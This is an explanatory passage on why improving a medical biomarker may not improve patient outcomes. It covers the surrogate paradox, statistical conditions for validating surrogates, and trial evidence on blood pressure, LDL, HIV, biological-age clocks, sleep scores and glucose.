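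Changing a biomarker that has no influence on the outcome does no harm in itself, but it provides no benefit to offset the treatment's toxicity. The patient in the worked example would therefore have a 13 percent risk of death instead of 11 percent. The treatment may also take the place of one that works.

In other cases the biomarker does matter, but the treatment also has an off-pathway effect, one that doesn't act through the biomarker, and its harm outweighs the benefit. Fleming and Powers treat CAST as the classic example. Off-pathway effects can also help patients, and the biomarker then understates the treatment's benefit. In one trial they describe, interferon gamma cut serious infections by 70 percent in patients with chronic granulomatous disease, a rare immune disorder, but had no detectable effect on laboratory tests of how well the patients' cells killed bacteria. The trial's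 designers had seriously considered using those tests as the main measure of success.

A biomarker can also make the less effective of two good treatments look better. In a Swedish trial of whooping cough vaccines, one vaccine produced a stronger response on two leading antibody measures but prevented only 58 percent of cases, while the other prevented 85 percent. Fleming and Powers think the better vaccine probably also worked through immune responses that the two measures did not cover. A program that chose the vaccine with the higher antibody readings would have chosen the less effective one.

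Third, the benefit may reverse beyond some level. Lowering very high blood glucose helps, but very low glucose can be fatal. Suppose the first unit of reduction in a biomarker lowers the risk of death from 10 to 9 percent, but the second raises it to 11 percent. The full reduction then harms the patient, even without any toxicity. NICE-SUGAR may be an example, because severely low glucose was much more common in the group with the lower target.

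The drugs used to reach a target can also cause harm themselves. Suppose two patients' biomarkers fall by the same 2 units, which cuts each patient's risk from 10 to 8 percent. One patient needs one drug and the other needs three, and each drug adds 1 percentage point of risk. The first patient ends up at 9 percent and the second at 11, although their readings are identical. This may have happened in ACCORD, where the extra risk of death appeared among patients whose HbA1c stayed high despite intensive treatment. Low average glucose is therefore unlikely to have harmed them.

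These last two explanations are hard to tell apart because a trial of a lower target changes both the level and the treatment needed to reach it. To separate them, researchers would have to reach the same level in different ways. TGC-Fast came close to doing this for NICE-SUGAR, and its results tentatively suggest that the main danger was the treatment used to reach the target range rather than the range itself.

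The timing of a measurement also matters. Fleming and Powers compare reteplase and alteplase, two drugs that dissolve the clot that causes a heart attack. An hour after treatment, 51 percent of patients on reteplase had good blood flow in the blocked artery, compared with 37 percent on alteplase. But in a trial of 15,000 patients, deaths within 30 days were almost equal, at 7.43 percent on reteplase and 7.22 percent on alteplase. When researchers looked again at the earlier trial, they found that at 30 minutes only 27 percent of patients on reteplase had good flow, compared with 39 percent on alteplase. Nobody knew how much flow a patient needed, or how soon, so researchers could not tell which measurement to rely on.

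### Why correlation is not enough

A biomarker can predict an outcome even if changing the biomarker doesn't affect that outcome, as with tobacco-stained fingers. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) explain in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that this can happen because milder disease leads to both better readings and longer survival. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Researchers can adjust for the confounders they have measured, but not for those they don't know about.

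In breast cancer, for example, surgeons find no remaining cancer in some patients who received drugs before the operation. These patients later relapse or die at less than half the rate of patients with remaining cancer. Yet across 12 randomized trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no remaining cancer accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in its effect on relapse or death.

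Surrogates may fail to predict the effects of treatment because of confounding, or because doctors react to the result. For example, doctors may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have cancer, which narrows the gap between those who responded well and those who did not. Buyse and colleagues consider such reactions arguably the most important reason surrogates fail. The problem can occur even if the surrogate lies on the only path from the treatment to survival. Any system that adjusts treatment after each reading creates the same problem for anyone who later studies its records, because patients with bad readings then receive different care.

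### Why a causal effect is not enough either

It seems reasonable to think that the problem disappears once researchers know that improving the biomarker causes better outcomes. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that it does not. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, with higher values of S and Y being better. Let ACE(T → S) be the average causal effect of the treatment on the surrogate, and so on. The surrogate paradox occurs when

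ACE(T → S) > 0 and ACE(S → Y) > 0, but ACE(T → Y) < 0.

This version is stricter than one based on association because it requires a better surrogate to cause better outcomes on average. The paradox can still occur, even with no off-pathway effect. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces an invented example from Chen, Geng and Jia about a heart rhythm drug. The table applies the example's probabilities to 1,000 patients, who differ in a way nobody has measured.

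| | 300 patients | 700 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Normal rhythm with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival with an abnormal rhythm | 0% | 98% |
| Survival with a normal rhythm | 98% | 99% |
| Effect of the drug on deaths | 56 more | 7 fewer |

On average, the drug raises the chance of a normal rhythm by 62 percentage points, and a normal rhythm raises the chance of survival by 30 points. Multiplying these effects gives a prediction of about 187 fewer deaths, but there are actually 49 more. This happens because the drug corrects the rhythm of people who would nearly all have survived anyway, and disrupts it in some of the people who need a normal rhythm to survive.

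The averages mislead because the drug and the rhythm have their largest effects on different people. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele to ask about any proposed surrogate, and one is whether this might be happening. The other two are whether the treatment might cause harm through a pathway that bypasses the surrogate, and whether confounding might explain the link between the surrogate and the outcome. Answering them takes judgment, and "probably not" to all three gives some confidence in the surrogate but no proof.

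Yin and colleagues proved that the paradox cannot occur if the surrogate's average effect on the outcome exceeds a certain threshold. The result applies to treatments without off-pathway effects, and to surrogates and outcomes that have only two values, such as a normal or abnormal rhythm. Researchers can calculate the threshold from the surrogate readings in a new trial and the outcomes of comparison patients in an earlier study.

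In the rhythm example, the threshold is the share of treated patients with an abnormal rhythm (7 percent) plus the share of untreated patients who have a normal rhythm and survive (30 percent), or 37 percentage points. The actual effect is 30 points, which is below the threshold, so a researcher could not have ruled out the paradox. An effect below the threshold means that the paradox is consistent with the data, but does not prove that it will occur.

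### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for surrogates that researchers still use as a starting point. Its central requirement is that among patients with the same surrogate value (S), the outcome (Y) does not depend on which treatment they received (T), or Y ⊥ T | S in symbols. For example, if systolic blood pressure meets this requirement for stroke, then among trial patients whose pressure ended up at 128 mm Hg, those who took the drug should have the same stroke rate as those who took the placebo.

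A harmful off-pathway effect should show up as extra strokes among treated patients when they are compared with untreated patients at the same blood pressure. However, *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that this comparison ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, so comparing patients who happen to have the same reading is different from setting their readings to the same value in an experiment.

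*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) has a short example in which a perfectly good treatment fails the test. Let U be a patient's underlying health, which nobody measures, and let

S = T + U and Y = S + U.

T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, so the treatment raises everyone's surrogate by 1 and, entirely through the surrogate, their outcome by 1. If two patients both have a surrogate value of 5, the untreated patient has unmeasured health U = 5 and an outcome of 10. The treatment contributed 1 to the treated patient's surrogate value, so that patient has U = 4 and an outcome of 9. The treated patient does worse at the same surrogate value, which makes the treatment appear harmful. An unmeasured difference in health can also hide a real harm.

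### Three conditions that rule out the paradox

Prentice's criterion requires that treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value have no difference in outcomes. A weaker condition, that the treated patients do no worse, is enough to rule out the surrogate paradox if two other conditions also hold. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, credit the three conditions to a 2002 paper by Wang and Taylor. Let μ₁(s) and μ₀(s) be the average outcomes of treated and untreated patients whose surrogate value is s, and let S₁ and S₀ be the surrogate values with and without treatment.

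1. The outcome improves with the surrogate, or at least never gets worse: μ₀(s) does not fall as s rises.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate throughout its distribution: P(S₁ > s) ≥ P(S₀ > s) at every level s.
3. There is no residual harm at a given surrogate value: μ₁(s) ≥ μ₀(s) at every level s.

The proof takes one line. Writing E for an average over patients,

E[μ₁(S₁)] ≥ E[μ₀(S₁)] ≥ E[μ₀(S₀)].

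The left side is the average outcome with treatment, and the right side is the average outcome without it. The first step uses the third condition, and the second step uses the other two.

Glucose, for example, is dangerous when it is too low as well as too high, so counting every reduction as an improvement can violate the first condition. The second condition requires more than a better average. Suppose a blood pressure drug causes very large falls in half of patients and a rise in the other half. The average may look excellent, but more patients could have a pressure above 160 mm Hg than without the drug, and those may be the patients who have strokes.

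Toxic drugs can violate the third condition, and so can treatments that change only a sign of disease, such as scrubbing tobacco stains off fingers. Among people with clean fingers, those who scrubbed off stains have more lung cancer than those whose fingers were already clean, because many of the people who scrubbed are smokers.

The three conditions are together sufficient but not necessary. The treatment in the example with S = T + U helps everybody, even though it violates the third condition because μ₁(s) = 2s − 1 and μ₀(s) = 2s. A violation is therefore a reason to investigate further but does not prove that a treatment is harmful.

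The conditions are much harder to meet when a biomarker is measured repeatedly. According to *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026), they must then hold given the patient's entire history of readings. Monthly blood pressure readings sorted into five bands can produce more than 240 million different histories in a year. Almost none of these would occur in any trial, so researchers have to assume that patients with similar histories respond alike.

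### Harm to some people when nobody's readings get worse

All three conditions concern averages, and a treatment that is good on average can still harm many people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) defines a version of the paradox for individuals. In its strictest form, the treatment worsens the outcome for some people even though it worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate harms nobody. The paper's example is warfarin, with stroke prevention as the surrogate and survival as the outcome. Warfarin prevents strokes in people with a common heart rhythm disorder, but it can also cause fatal bleeding in the same patients.

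A looser form of the paradox allows a few exceptions. If the treatment worsens the surrogate for at most 2 percent of people, and improving the surrogate harms at most 3 percent, the paradox occurs when the treatment harms more than 5 percent.

Ma and colleagues constructed a numerical example of the strict form. The treatment doesn't worsen anyone's surrogate and raises the share of patients with a good outcome by 3 percentage points, yet it harms 23.5 percent of patients. Since the net gain is 3 points, it helps 26.5 percent and makes no difference to the remaining 50 percent.

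The harm in this example must come from off-pathway effects, which bypass the surrogate, because the effects that act through the surrogate hurt no one. The example still satisfies Prentice's criterion. Treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value have the same average outcome because the off-pathway harms and benefits cancel out exactly among them.

Randomized trials cannot show how many people a treatment harms in this way, because we see each participant's outcome either with the treatment or without it, never both. Suppose that half the patients survive in both the drug group and the placebo group. This could happen if the drug did nothing, or if it saved everyone who would have died without it and killed everyone who would have survived.

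A trial can set limits on the share of patients a treatment harms, and these limits are tighter when bad outcomes are rare. If 90 percent of patients survive without a drug and 91 percent survive with it, the drug killed between 0 and 9 percent of the patients who took it, because only 9 percent of them died.

A small net gain across the population may be enough for a health agency to approve a drug, but a person deciding whether to take it wants to know whether they are one of the 265 or one of the 235. Their biomarker doesn't reveal which, because it gets no worse in either group. A program that tailors treatment to each person's biomarker response may therefore have no information about the difference that matters most to that person.

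Other information about the person may help. For instance, a history of bleeding is a sign that warfarin could be especially dangerous. Ma and colleagues note that researchers could avoid the individual paradox if they measured everything that makes people respond differently and then studied similar people together. But researchers tend to use surrogates for diseases whose mechanisms they do not fully understand, so they seldom know what to measure.

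*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this uncertainty by preparing for the worst case. It scores a surrogate by how much using it improves predictions of each person's treatment effect. The score depends on how a person's outcome with treatment relates to their outcome without it, which nobody can observe, so the method considers a range of possible relationships and uses the surrogate in the way that gives the best worst-case score. If the surrogate could be seriously misleading, the method gives it a weight close to zero.

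Because the method is cautious, it may also discard a surrogate that would have been useful. It ensures that a treatment's overall effects on the adjusted surrogate and on the outcome do not go in opposite directions, but only within the range of relationships the analyst has chosen to consider. Some patients may still be harmed. Liu and colleagues illustrated the method with 18-month change in kidney function as a surrogate for two-year change in the same measurement, which is a much easier test than predicting kidney failure or death.

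### How resilient is a surrogate to change?

Checking the three conditions in a completed trial is of limited use, because researchers who measured both the surrogate and the outcome already know whether the treatment helped. Hsiao and Parast argue that the important question is whether the paradox will occur in a new study that measures only the surrogate. Researchers can settle this from the old results only if the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome stays the same. Different patients or a different way of giving the treatment could change it.

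In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) ask how much the relationship between a surrogate and an outcome would have to change before a treatment that looks beneficial turned out to be harmful. Their method uses an old study, A, which measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new study, B, which measured only the surrogate. From study A, they estimate two curves that give the average outcome at each surrogate value, one for treated patients and one for untreated patients. They then randomly change the shape of both curves, apply them to the surrogate readings from study B, and calculate what the treatment's effect on the outcome would be. They repeat this many times, for example 500.

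The resilience probability is the share of repetitions in which the treatment comes out as harmful. Despite the name, a lower value is better, although one sentence in the paper's discussion incorrectly states the opposite. The resilience bound is a pessimistic estimate of the treatment's effect, such as the value that 90 percent of the repetitions exceed. The resilience set contains all the assumptions about the size and shape of the bending for which this estimate is at least zero.

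Hsiao and colleagues tried the method on two HIV trials, with 830 and 352 patients, that compared three-drug treatment with two-drug treatment. The surrogate was the change in CD4 count over 24 weeks, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The resilience probability was 0.014, or 7 harmful results in 500 repetitions, and the resilience bound was above zero. Hsiao and colleagues concluded that the risk of the paradox may be low. But the amount of virus is itself a biomarker, so the result does not show that three-drug treatment was unlikely to shorten patients' lives.

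The resilience probability also depends heavily on an assumption. In the main version of the method, it is approximately

p = Φ(−m / d),

where m is the benefit that the original curves from study A would predict for study B, d is the spread in that benefit that the random bending produces, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m is twice d, the probability is about 2 percent. If the researcher allows twice as much spread, it rises to about 16 percent, with no change in the data. Hsiao and colleagues chose the amount of bending themselves, because a single earlier study cannot show how much the curves vary between studies. In the HIV example, allowing larger and smoother departures from study A made the resilience bound negative.

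So the resilience probability is closer to a stress test than to a forecast of how often the paradox happens in practice. It is most informative when the conclusion still holds under changes larger than anyone considers plausible. The method also assumes that the curves for study B are centered on those from study A. If the new treatment has a toxic effect that the old one lacked, the curve for treated patients could be lower everywhere, and random bending around the old curve may seldom produce such a shift.

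Hsiao and Parast (2026) replace the hand-picked amount of bending with an estimate from several earlier trials, and apply the new version to schizophrenia trials. This is an improvement where such trials exist, but it assumes the new study belongs to the same family as the old ones. That assumption may fail for a drug that works in a new way or a combination of drugs that no trial has tested.

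## When is a biomarker reliable enough to be a target?

A biomarker is reliable enough to be a target when many randomized trials have shown that treatments which improve it also improve patients' outcomes, roughly in proportion. Blood pressure, LDL cholesterol and the amount of HIV in the blood meet this standard for particular treatments and patients. Many biomarkers that regulators accept in drug trials have much weaker published evidence behind them. The scores that consumer devices calculate, such as biological age or sleep quality, may predict risk, but there is little evidence that improving them helps people.

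### Blood pressure

The Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (SPRINT) tested a target directly by randomly assigning 9,361 people aged 50 or over to a systolic pressure target below 120 mm Hg or below 140. All had a raised cardiovascular risk, and none had diabetes or a previous stroke. After a year, average systolic pressure was 121 mm Hg in the group with the lower target and 136 in the other group.

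The investigators stopped the trial early, as in CAST and ACCORD, but this time because the treatment was working. After a median of 3.3 years, 155 people in the intensive group had died, compared with 210 in the standard group, or about one fewer death for every 85 people treated intensively.

Stopping SPRINT early may have exaggerated the benefit, but the wider evidence also shows one. The American College of Cardiology's *Intensive BP Control Provides Net Benefit* (2025) summarizes Xiaofan Guo and colleagues' analysis of six trials, including SPRINT, with 80,220 participants in total. Heart attack, stroke, heart failure or cardiovascular death occurred in 5.3 percent of people with intensive targets and 7.1 percent of the others. The death rate was 13 percent lower with intensive treatment.

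For every 1,000 people, intensive treatment prevented about 17 cardiovascular events but also caused about 18 adverse events, such as low blood pressure or fainting. Guo and colleagues found a net benefit after weighting the events by seriousness, since most people would rather faint than have a stroke. Someone who is frail and likely to break a hip in a fall might choose different weights.

*Pharmacological blood-pressure lowering for the prevention of cardiovascular disease and death* (Zeng, Bidel and colleagues, 2026) combined 46 trials with 285,124 participants. Each 5 mm Hg fall in systolic pressure cut major cardiovascular events by about 10 percent, even among people who started below 120 mm Hg. The trials included drugs from five main classes, which lower pressure in different ways and have different side effects, so the benefit is unlikely to come from a single drug's effect on something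 other than blood pressure.

It is less clear how low the target should go. *Clinical benefit of systolic blood pressure within the target range among patients*, a reanalysis of SPRINT and ACCORD's blood pressure trial, found a benefit down to 110–120 mm Hg but more cardiovascular events and deaths among people whose pressure fell very low. That comparison groups people by the pressure they reached, which was not randomly assigned, and serious illness can itself lower blood pressure. The finding justifies caution about very low readings but does not prove that they caused the additional events and deaths.

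### LDL cholesterol and HIV

Evidence from several kinds of treatment also supports using LDL cholesterol as a target. *Statin vs Nonstatin Therapies for Lowering LDL-C* describes how Marc Sabatine and colleagues pooled 49 trials of nine ways to lower LDL, with 312,175 participants. Newswise's *Study Compares CV Risk Reduction of Statin vs Nonstatin Therapies* reports that each reduction of 1 mmol/L (39 mg/dL) was associated with a 23 percent lower risk of major vascular events. The researchers thought nonstatin treatments were most likely to match statins if they also made the body produce more LDL receptors, which remove LDL from the blood.

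The effect on survival is smaller and depends on the patient's starting LDL. Across 34 trials with 270,288 participants, 7.1 percent of people died with more intensive LDL lowering and 7.7 percent with less. Deaths fell only in trials where the average starting LDL was at least 100 mg/dL. The trials also differed in their drugs and length, so starting LDL may not fully explain this pattern. Still, the evidence that a program will prolong someone's life by lowering their LDL is weaker if they start at 90 mg/dL than if they start at 160.

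HIV is the simplest case because the biomarker, viral load, measures the cause of the disease. The virus destroys immune cells, and antiretroviral drugs stop it from multiplying. In a US trial published in 1997, 1,156 patients with advanced infection took two such drugs, with or without a third that suppressed the virus further. Six percent of those on three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 percent of those on two. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) calls a fall in viral load a reliable predictor of slower progression to AIDS. Viral load doesn't measure a drug's side effects, so doctors have to monitor those separately.

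### How researchers validate a surrogate

Researchers usually draw on three kinds of evidence to validate a biomarker, which *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, 2026) describes for agencies that decide whether a treatment is worth paying for. The first is biological plausibility, a believable account of how the biomarker influences the outcome. The second is individual-level association, meaning that patients with better readings have better outcomes. The third is trial-level association, meaning that treatments with larger effects on the biomarker have larger effects on the outcome. This third kind is the most important for predicting what a treatment will do.

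To measure trial-level association, researchers collect randomized trials that recorded both the biomarker and the outcome. Each trial becomes one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the biomarker on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. They then fit a line:

effect on outcome = a + b × (effect on biomarker) + e

The slope, b, is how much extra benefit comes with each unit of improvement in the biomarker. The intercept, a, is the predicted effect of a treatment that leaves the biomarker unchanged. It should be close to zero, and if it isn't, the treatments may share an off-pathway effect. The last term, e, is each trial's distance from the line, which includes chance and any off-pathway effects specific to its treatment. R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line explains.

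A measure can track outcomes in individual patients even if a treatment's effect on the measure doesn't predict its effect on outcomes, as the breast cancer trials showed. Disease-free survival, the time until a cancer returns or the patient dies, was a much better predictor in colon cancer. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) reports an R² of 0.9 between disease-free survival and overall survival across 15 trials of drug treatment after surgery. Part of that agreement is automatic because both measures count deaths, which a blood test doesn't.

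Agencies disagree on how strong the association must be. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care accepts a surrogate as valid only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation, R, is at least 0.85. It treats a surrogate as invalid if the upper end is 0.7 or less. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an R² of 0.49, which leaves about half the variation in outcomes unexplained. Kemp and Prasad call the cut-offs arbitrary but useful. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence instead asks how accurately the surrogate predicts the outcome.

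The R² between drugs' effects on a biomarker and their effects on health depends partly on which trials exist. If every drug lowers blood pressure by about 10 mm Hg, R² may be low even if blood pressure is an excellent surrogate for strokes. The surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the biomarker that predicts a real benefit, can be more informative. Suppose each 1 mm Hg fall predicts 2 percent fewer strokes, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points for any new trial. A drug would then have to lower blood pressure by more than 4 mm Hg before researchers could confidently predict any reduction in strokes. Kemp and Prasad warn that if researchers try many possible thresholds, one may look convincing by chance.

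The graph itself can mislead. Each point estimates two treatment effects from the same patients, so the errors in those estimates are related. Bujkiewicz and colleagues consider simple unweighted regression unsuitable because it ignores this uncertainty, and recommend models that account for the errors in both effects. Missing trials can also distort the graph. Kemp and Prasad describe a review of 36 cancer validation studies, only five of which attempted an exhaustive search for trials. Those five identified 684 relevant trials but could obtain data from only 352. If the missing trials were less favorable to the surrogate, it would look more reliable than it is.

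### Why validation may not transfer

Gosho and colleagues stress that a surrogate is useful only for a stated outcome, class of treatment and population. Torcetrapib shows why the class matters, since it lowered LDL but raised the death rate. HbA1c can also mislead, as the diabetes drug rosiglitazone shows. Regulators approved it in 1999 and 2000 because it lowered blood glucose. Later trials found no cardiovascular benefit and more hospital stays for heart failure (Ciani, Manyara and Taylor, 2022, *Need for better reporting of trials with surrogate endpoints*).

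Reviewers sometimes make this distinction. *Surrogate outcomes*, a study of Canada's Common Drug Review, reports that reviewers accepted viral load for every HIV drug. They never questioned HbA1c for insulin in type 1 diabetes, but did not accept it for two of the three oral drugs for type 2 diabetes.

The population matters even for blood pressure. In Zeng and colleagues' analysis, a 5 mm Hg fall cut major cardiovascular events by 12 percent among people with kidney disease but no diabetes. Among people with both conditions, the estimate was 4 percent, and the data were compatible with no benefit. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant, so it may shrink in later trials. But a program that assumed the same benefit for everyone could overestimate how much another drug would help a patient with both conditions.

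SPRINT's protocol also encouraged doctors to use drug classes already known to prevent cardiovascular events, and people in the intensive group took an average of 2.8 drugs, compared with 1.8 in the standard group. Staff took three seated readings with an automated device and averaged them. The trial therefore supports a target below 120 mm Hg when doctors reach it with those drugs and measure it that way. It gives much less support to a program that relies on a watch's estimate and reaches 120 with whichever product lowers that estimate most.

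Suppose a new supplement lowers systolic pressure by 5 mm Hg. Its seller might promise 10 percent fewer cardiovascular events, but that figure comes from drug trials, and Zeng and colleagues' data excluded non-drug treatments. The supplement probably has some benefit through lower pressure, since five classes of drug prevent events that way, but its off-pathway effect is unknown. The off-pathway effect of an untested combination is also unknown, because two treatments that are safe separately may interact.

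*Long‐term mortality in the SPRINT cohort* (Jaeger, Gaussoin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier follow-up in which participants' blood pressure rose after the trial ended and the survival benefit shrank. This suggests that people have to keep their blood pressure low to keep the benefit, although participants no longer had assigned targets by then. The trial lasted about three years, so it cannot show the effects of intensive treatment over decades.

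### How many surrogates have this support?

Since 2018, the FDA has published a table of surrogate endpoints for drug approval. Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak (2022), in *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints*, count more than 100 combinations of disease and patient population for which the agency uses surrogates. A listing means the FDA may accept the surrogate, but it doesn't show how strong the published evidence for it is.

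In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments*, Wallach and colleagues (2024) looked for that evidence in analyses that pooled clinical trials. They searched for analyses of 37 surrogate markers from the table, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer, and found none for 22 of the markers (59 percent).

For the other 15 markers, 54 pooled analyses examined 109 pairings of a marker with an outcome. Of the 59 pairings with a reported correlation or R², only 10 had at least one result that met the survey's standard for high strength, a correlation of at least 0.85. The remaining 50 pairings had only other statistics, such as slopes, and about half had a statistically significant result. A significant slope shows that the marker and outcome are related, but the marker may still poorly predict a new treatment's effect on the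 outcome.

A marker may be valid even if the analysis is missing. Some diseases are so rare that there may never be enough trials to graph, and the FDA can see company data that others cannot. But the survey shows that the public evidence for most of these markers is too limited to tell a good target from a bad one.

Later surveys suggest that drug trials still commonly rely on surrogates. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* (2024) examined 105 uses of drugs that received traditional FDA approval between 2013 and 2023. For 61 of them, the main trials used only surrogate markers as primary endpoints. Nineteen of those 61 relied on a marker that the FDA's table either omitted or listed only for a different disease. Craven (2025), in *Study*, reports that most trials behind 50 accelerated approvals outside cancer also used surrogates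 as their main measure.

Kemp and Prasad describe 36 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2004 and 2008 because the drugs improved a surrogate endpoint. After a median of 4.4 years, later trials had shown longer survival for only five of these uses, or about one in seven. Trials had shown no improvement for 18, and the effect of the other 13 was still unknown. A finding of no improvement can mean that the trial was too small to detect one, or that patients in the comparison group later received the drug.

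Surrogates may also make treatments look more effective than they are. Ciani and colleagues cite an analysis in which trials with a surrogate as the main outcome reported effects more than 40 percent larger than trials that measured outcomes important to patients. The confidence interval was wide, from 5 to 104 percent. An optimizer that compares one drug's effect on a biomarker with another drug's effect on survival would tend to favor the first drug.

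### Planning for the worst case

Trial-level validation needs many trials, and often there are only one or two. The framework by Liu and colleagues asks how much weight a surrogate deserves when researchers must learn from a single earlier trial. For each person, let ΔS be the treatment's effect on the surrogate and ΔY its effect on the outcome. If β is the weight given to the surrogate, its usefulness is

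U(β) = E[(ΔY)²] − E[(ΔY − βΔS)²].

U is the reduction in prediction error from using the surrogate. Ignoring the surrogate means setting β to zero, which makes U zero. A negative U means that the surrogate is worse than no information. Since nobody can observe ΔS or ΔY for an individual, the method picks the β with the highest worst-case U.

As an illustration, Liu and colleagues tried to use the change in kidney function at 18 months as a surrogate to predict how a very-low-protein diet affected two-year kidney function in a trial of 255 patients. On a scale where zero means no dependable value, the surrogate scored 0.60 when they learned its weight from a trial of the drug dapagliflozin, 0.28 from another diet trial, and zero from a trial of the drug aliskiren. The aliskiren trial was the largest, with 8,150 patients, so more data did not guarantee a more useful surrogate. However, the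 scores were so uncertain that chance could explain much of the difference between them.

The cautious method underestimated the diet's benefit, which was measured at 1.7 units of kidney function. Using data from the aliskiren trial, it predicted no benefit, while a standard method predicted 3.9 units. Using data from the dapagliflozin trial, it predicted 1.2 units, and the standard method was slightly closer at 1.5.

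The framework also adjusts for differences in age, sex and kidney function between the earlier patients and the new ones. It assumes that people who match on these characteristics respond alike in both groups, which is doubtful when the earlier trial tested a different treatment.

A good score does not rule out the ordinary surrogate paradox either. Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by 1 point and lowers the outcome by 1 point in eight of ten patients, and raises the surrogate by 5 points and the outcome by 3 in the other two. The effects are positively aligned in the framework's sense, because the average of ΔS × ΔY is 2.2. Yet the average surrogate rises by 1.8 points while the average outcome falls by 0.2. Liu and colleagues give separate conditions that rule out the paradox.

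The method is most useful as a default for an optimizer's designer, since it gives a biomarker no weight until the data justify some. But it needs at least one trial that measured both the biomarker and the outcome, and many consumer scores have no such trial.

### Biological age

Biological-age clocks are formulas that estimate a person's age or risk of death from measurements of the body. Many use DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on DNA that changes over a lifetime. Researchers trained one clock, GrimAge, to predict time to death, and people whose GrimAge is higher than their calendar age die sooner on average.

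That evidence supports GrimAge only as a predictor. GrimAge includes an estimate of how much a person has smoked, based on traces that smoking leaves in DNA methylation. A treatment that erased those traces would lower GrimAge without repairing the person's lungs.

The CALERIE trial tested whether a treatment could change the clocks by randomly assigning 220 healthy adults to two years of eating less or to their usual diet. One clock, DunedinPACE, showed 2 to 3 percent slower aging in the group that ate less, but GrimAge and another clock, PhenoAge, showed no clear change. An optimizer would therefore have judged the diet a success or a failure depending on which clock it used.

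The researchers noted that in other studies, people who age that much more slowly have a 10 to 15 percent lower risk of death. But this is a correlation across individuals, and CALERIE was far too small and short to show whether the diet extended life.

### Heart rate variability and sleep scores

Heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, is a good predictor of death in some patients. In a 1987 study of 808 heart attack survivors, those with the lowest variability were about five times as likely to die as those with the highest.

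Raising heart rate variability does not necessarily improve health. In experiments on dogs that had survived heart attacks, a low dose of the drug scopolamine raised variability but did not prevent fatal heart rhythms. Slow breathing also raises variability within minutes, so a person could improve the reading just by breathing slowly during the measurement. Exercise can raise variability too, but the reasons to recommend exercise come from studies of exercise itself.

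Sleep scores usually combine estimates of how long, how steadily and how deeply a person slept. People who sleep very little have higher death rates, but so do people who sleep unusually long, probably in part because illness makes them tired. A sedative might improve an older person's score but also make them more likely to fall.

The closest large test, the SAVE trial, concerned sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. It randomly assigned 2,717 people with apnea and cardiovascular disease to usual care with or without a machine that keeps the airway open. The machine cut breathing interruptions from 29 to about 4 an hour while people used it, but 17.0 percent of those assigned to it had a cardiovascular event, compared with 15.4 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Those assigned to the machine used it for only about three hours a night,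 so longer use might have worked better. They did feel less sleepy, which is a benefit in itself and one that a program can ask users about directly.

### Glucose readings in people without diabetes

A continuous glucose monitor is a sensor under the skin that estimates glucose every few minutes. It helps people who take insulin avoid dangerously low glucose. In people without diabetes, higher glucose on standard blood tests predicts diabetes and heart disease, but that doesn't show that flattening the rise after each meal prevents either disease.

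The ACE trial in China tested whether reducing the rise in glucose after meals prevents cardiovascular events in people without diabetes. It gave the glucose-lowering drug acarbose or a placebo to 6,522 people with heart disease and glucose levels between normal and diabetic. Over about five years, 14.4 percent had a cardiovascular event on acarbose and 14.7 percent on placebo. Fewer people on acarbose developed diabetes, but doctors diagnose diabetes by measuring glucose, so this result partly reflects the drug's effect on the biomarker. Healthy people with normal glucose would probably benefit even less from lowering it.

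### Which markers deserve to be targets?

The table ranks markers by the evidence that changing them helps, which can differ greatly from how well they predict risk.

| Marker | Support as a target | Where the support applies or fails |
|---|---|---|
| HIV viral load | Strong | Antiretroviral drugs, for preventing AIDS and death |
| Blood pressure | Strong | Established drugs, for preventing cardiovascular events; uncertain at very low pressures |
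| LDL cholesterol | Strong for some treatments | Statins and other drugs that increase LDL receptors; failed for torcetrapib |
| HbA1c in type 2 diabetes | Mixed | Depends on the drug, the patient and how low the target is |
| Glucose readings without diabetes | Weak | Lowering glucose after meals did not prevent cardiovascular events in ACE |
| Biological-age clocks | Unproven | Predict death, but clocks disagree about the same treatment |
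| Heart rate variability | Unproven | Predicts death after a heart attack, but is easy to raise without a lasting benefit |
| Sleep scores | Unproven | How rested a person feels is a better measure of daily benefit |
| HDL cholesterol, extra heartbeats, near-normal hemoglobin in kidney disease | Evidence against | Large trials found serious harm from treatments that improved them |

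## Which automated systems already manage health by measured targets?

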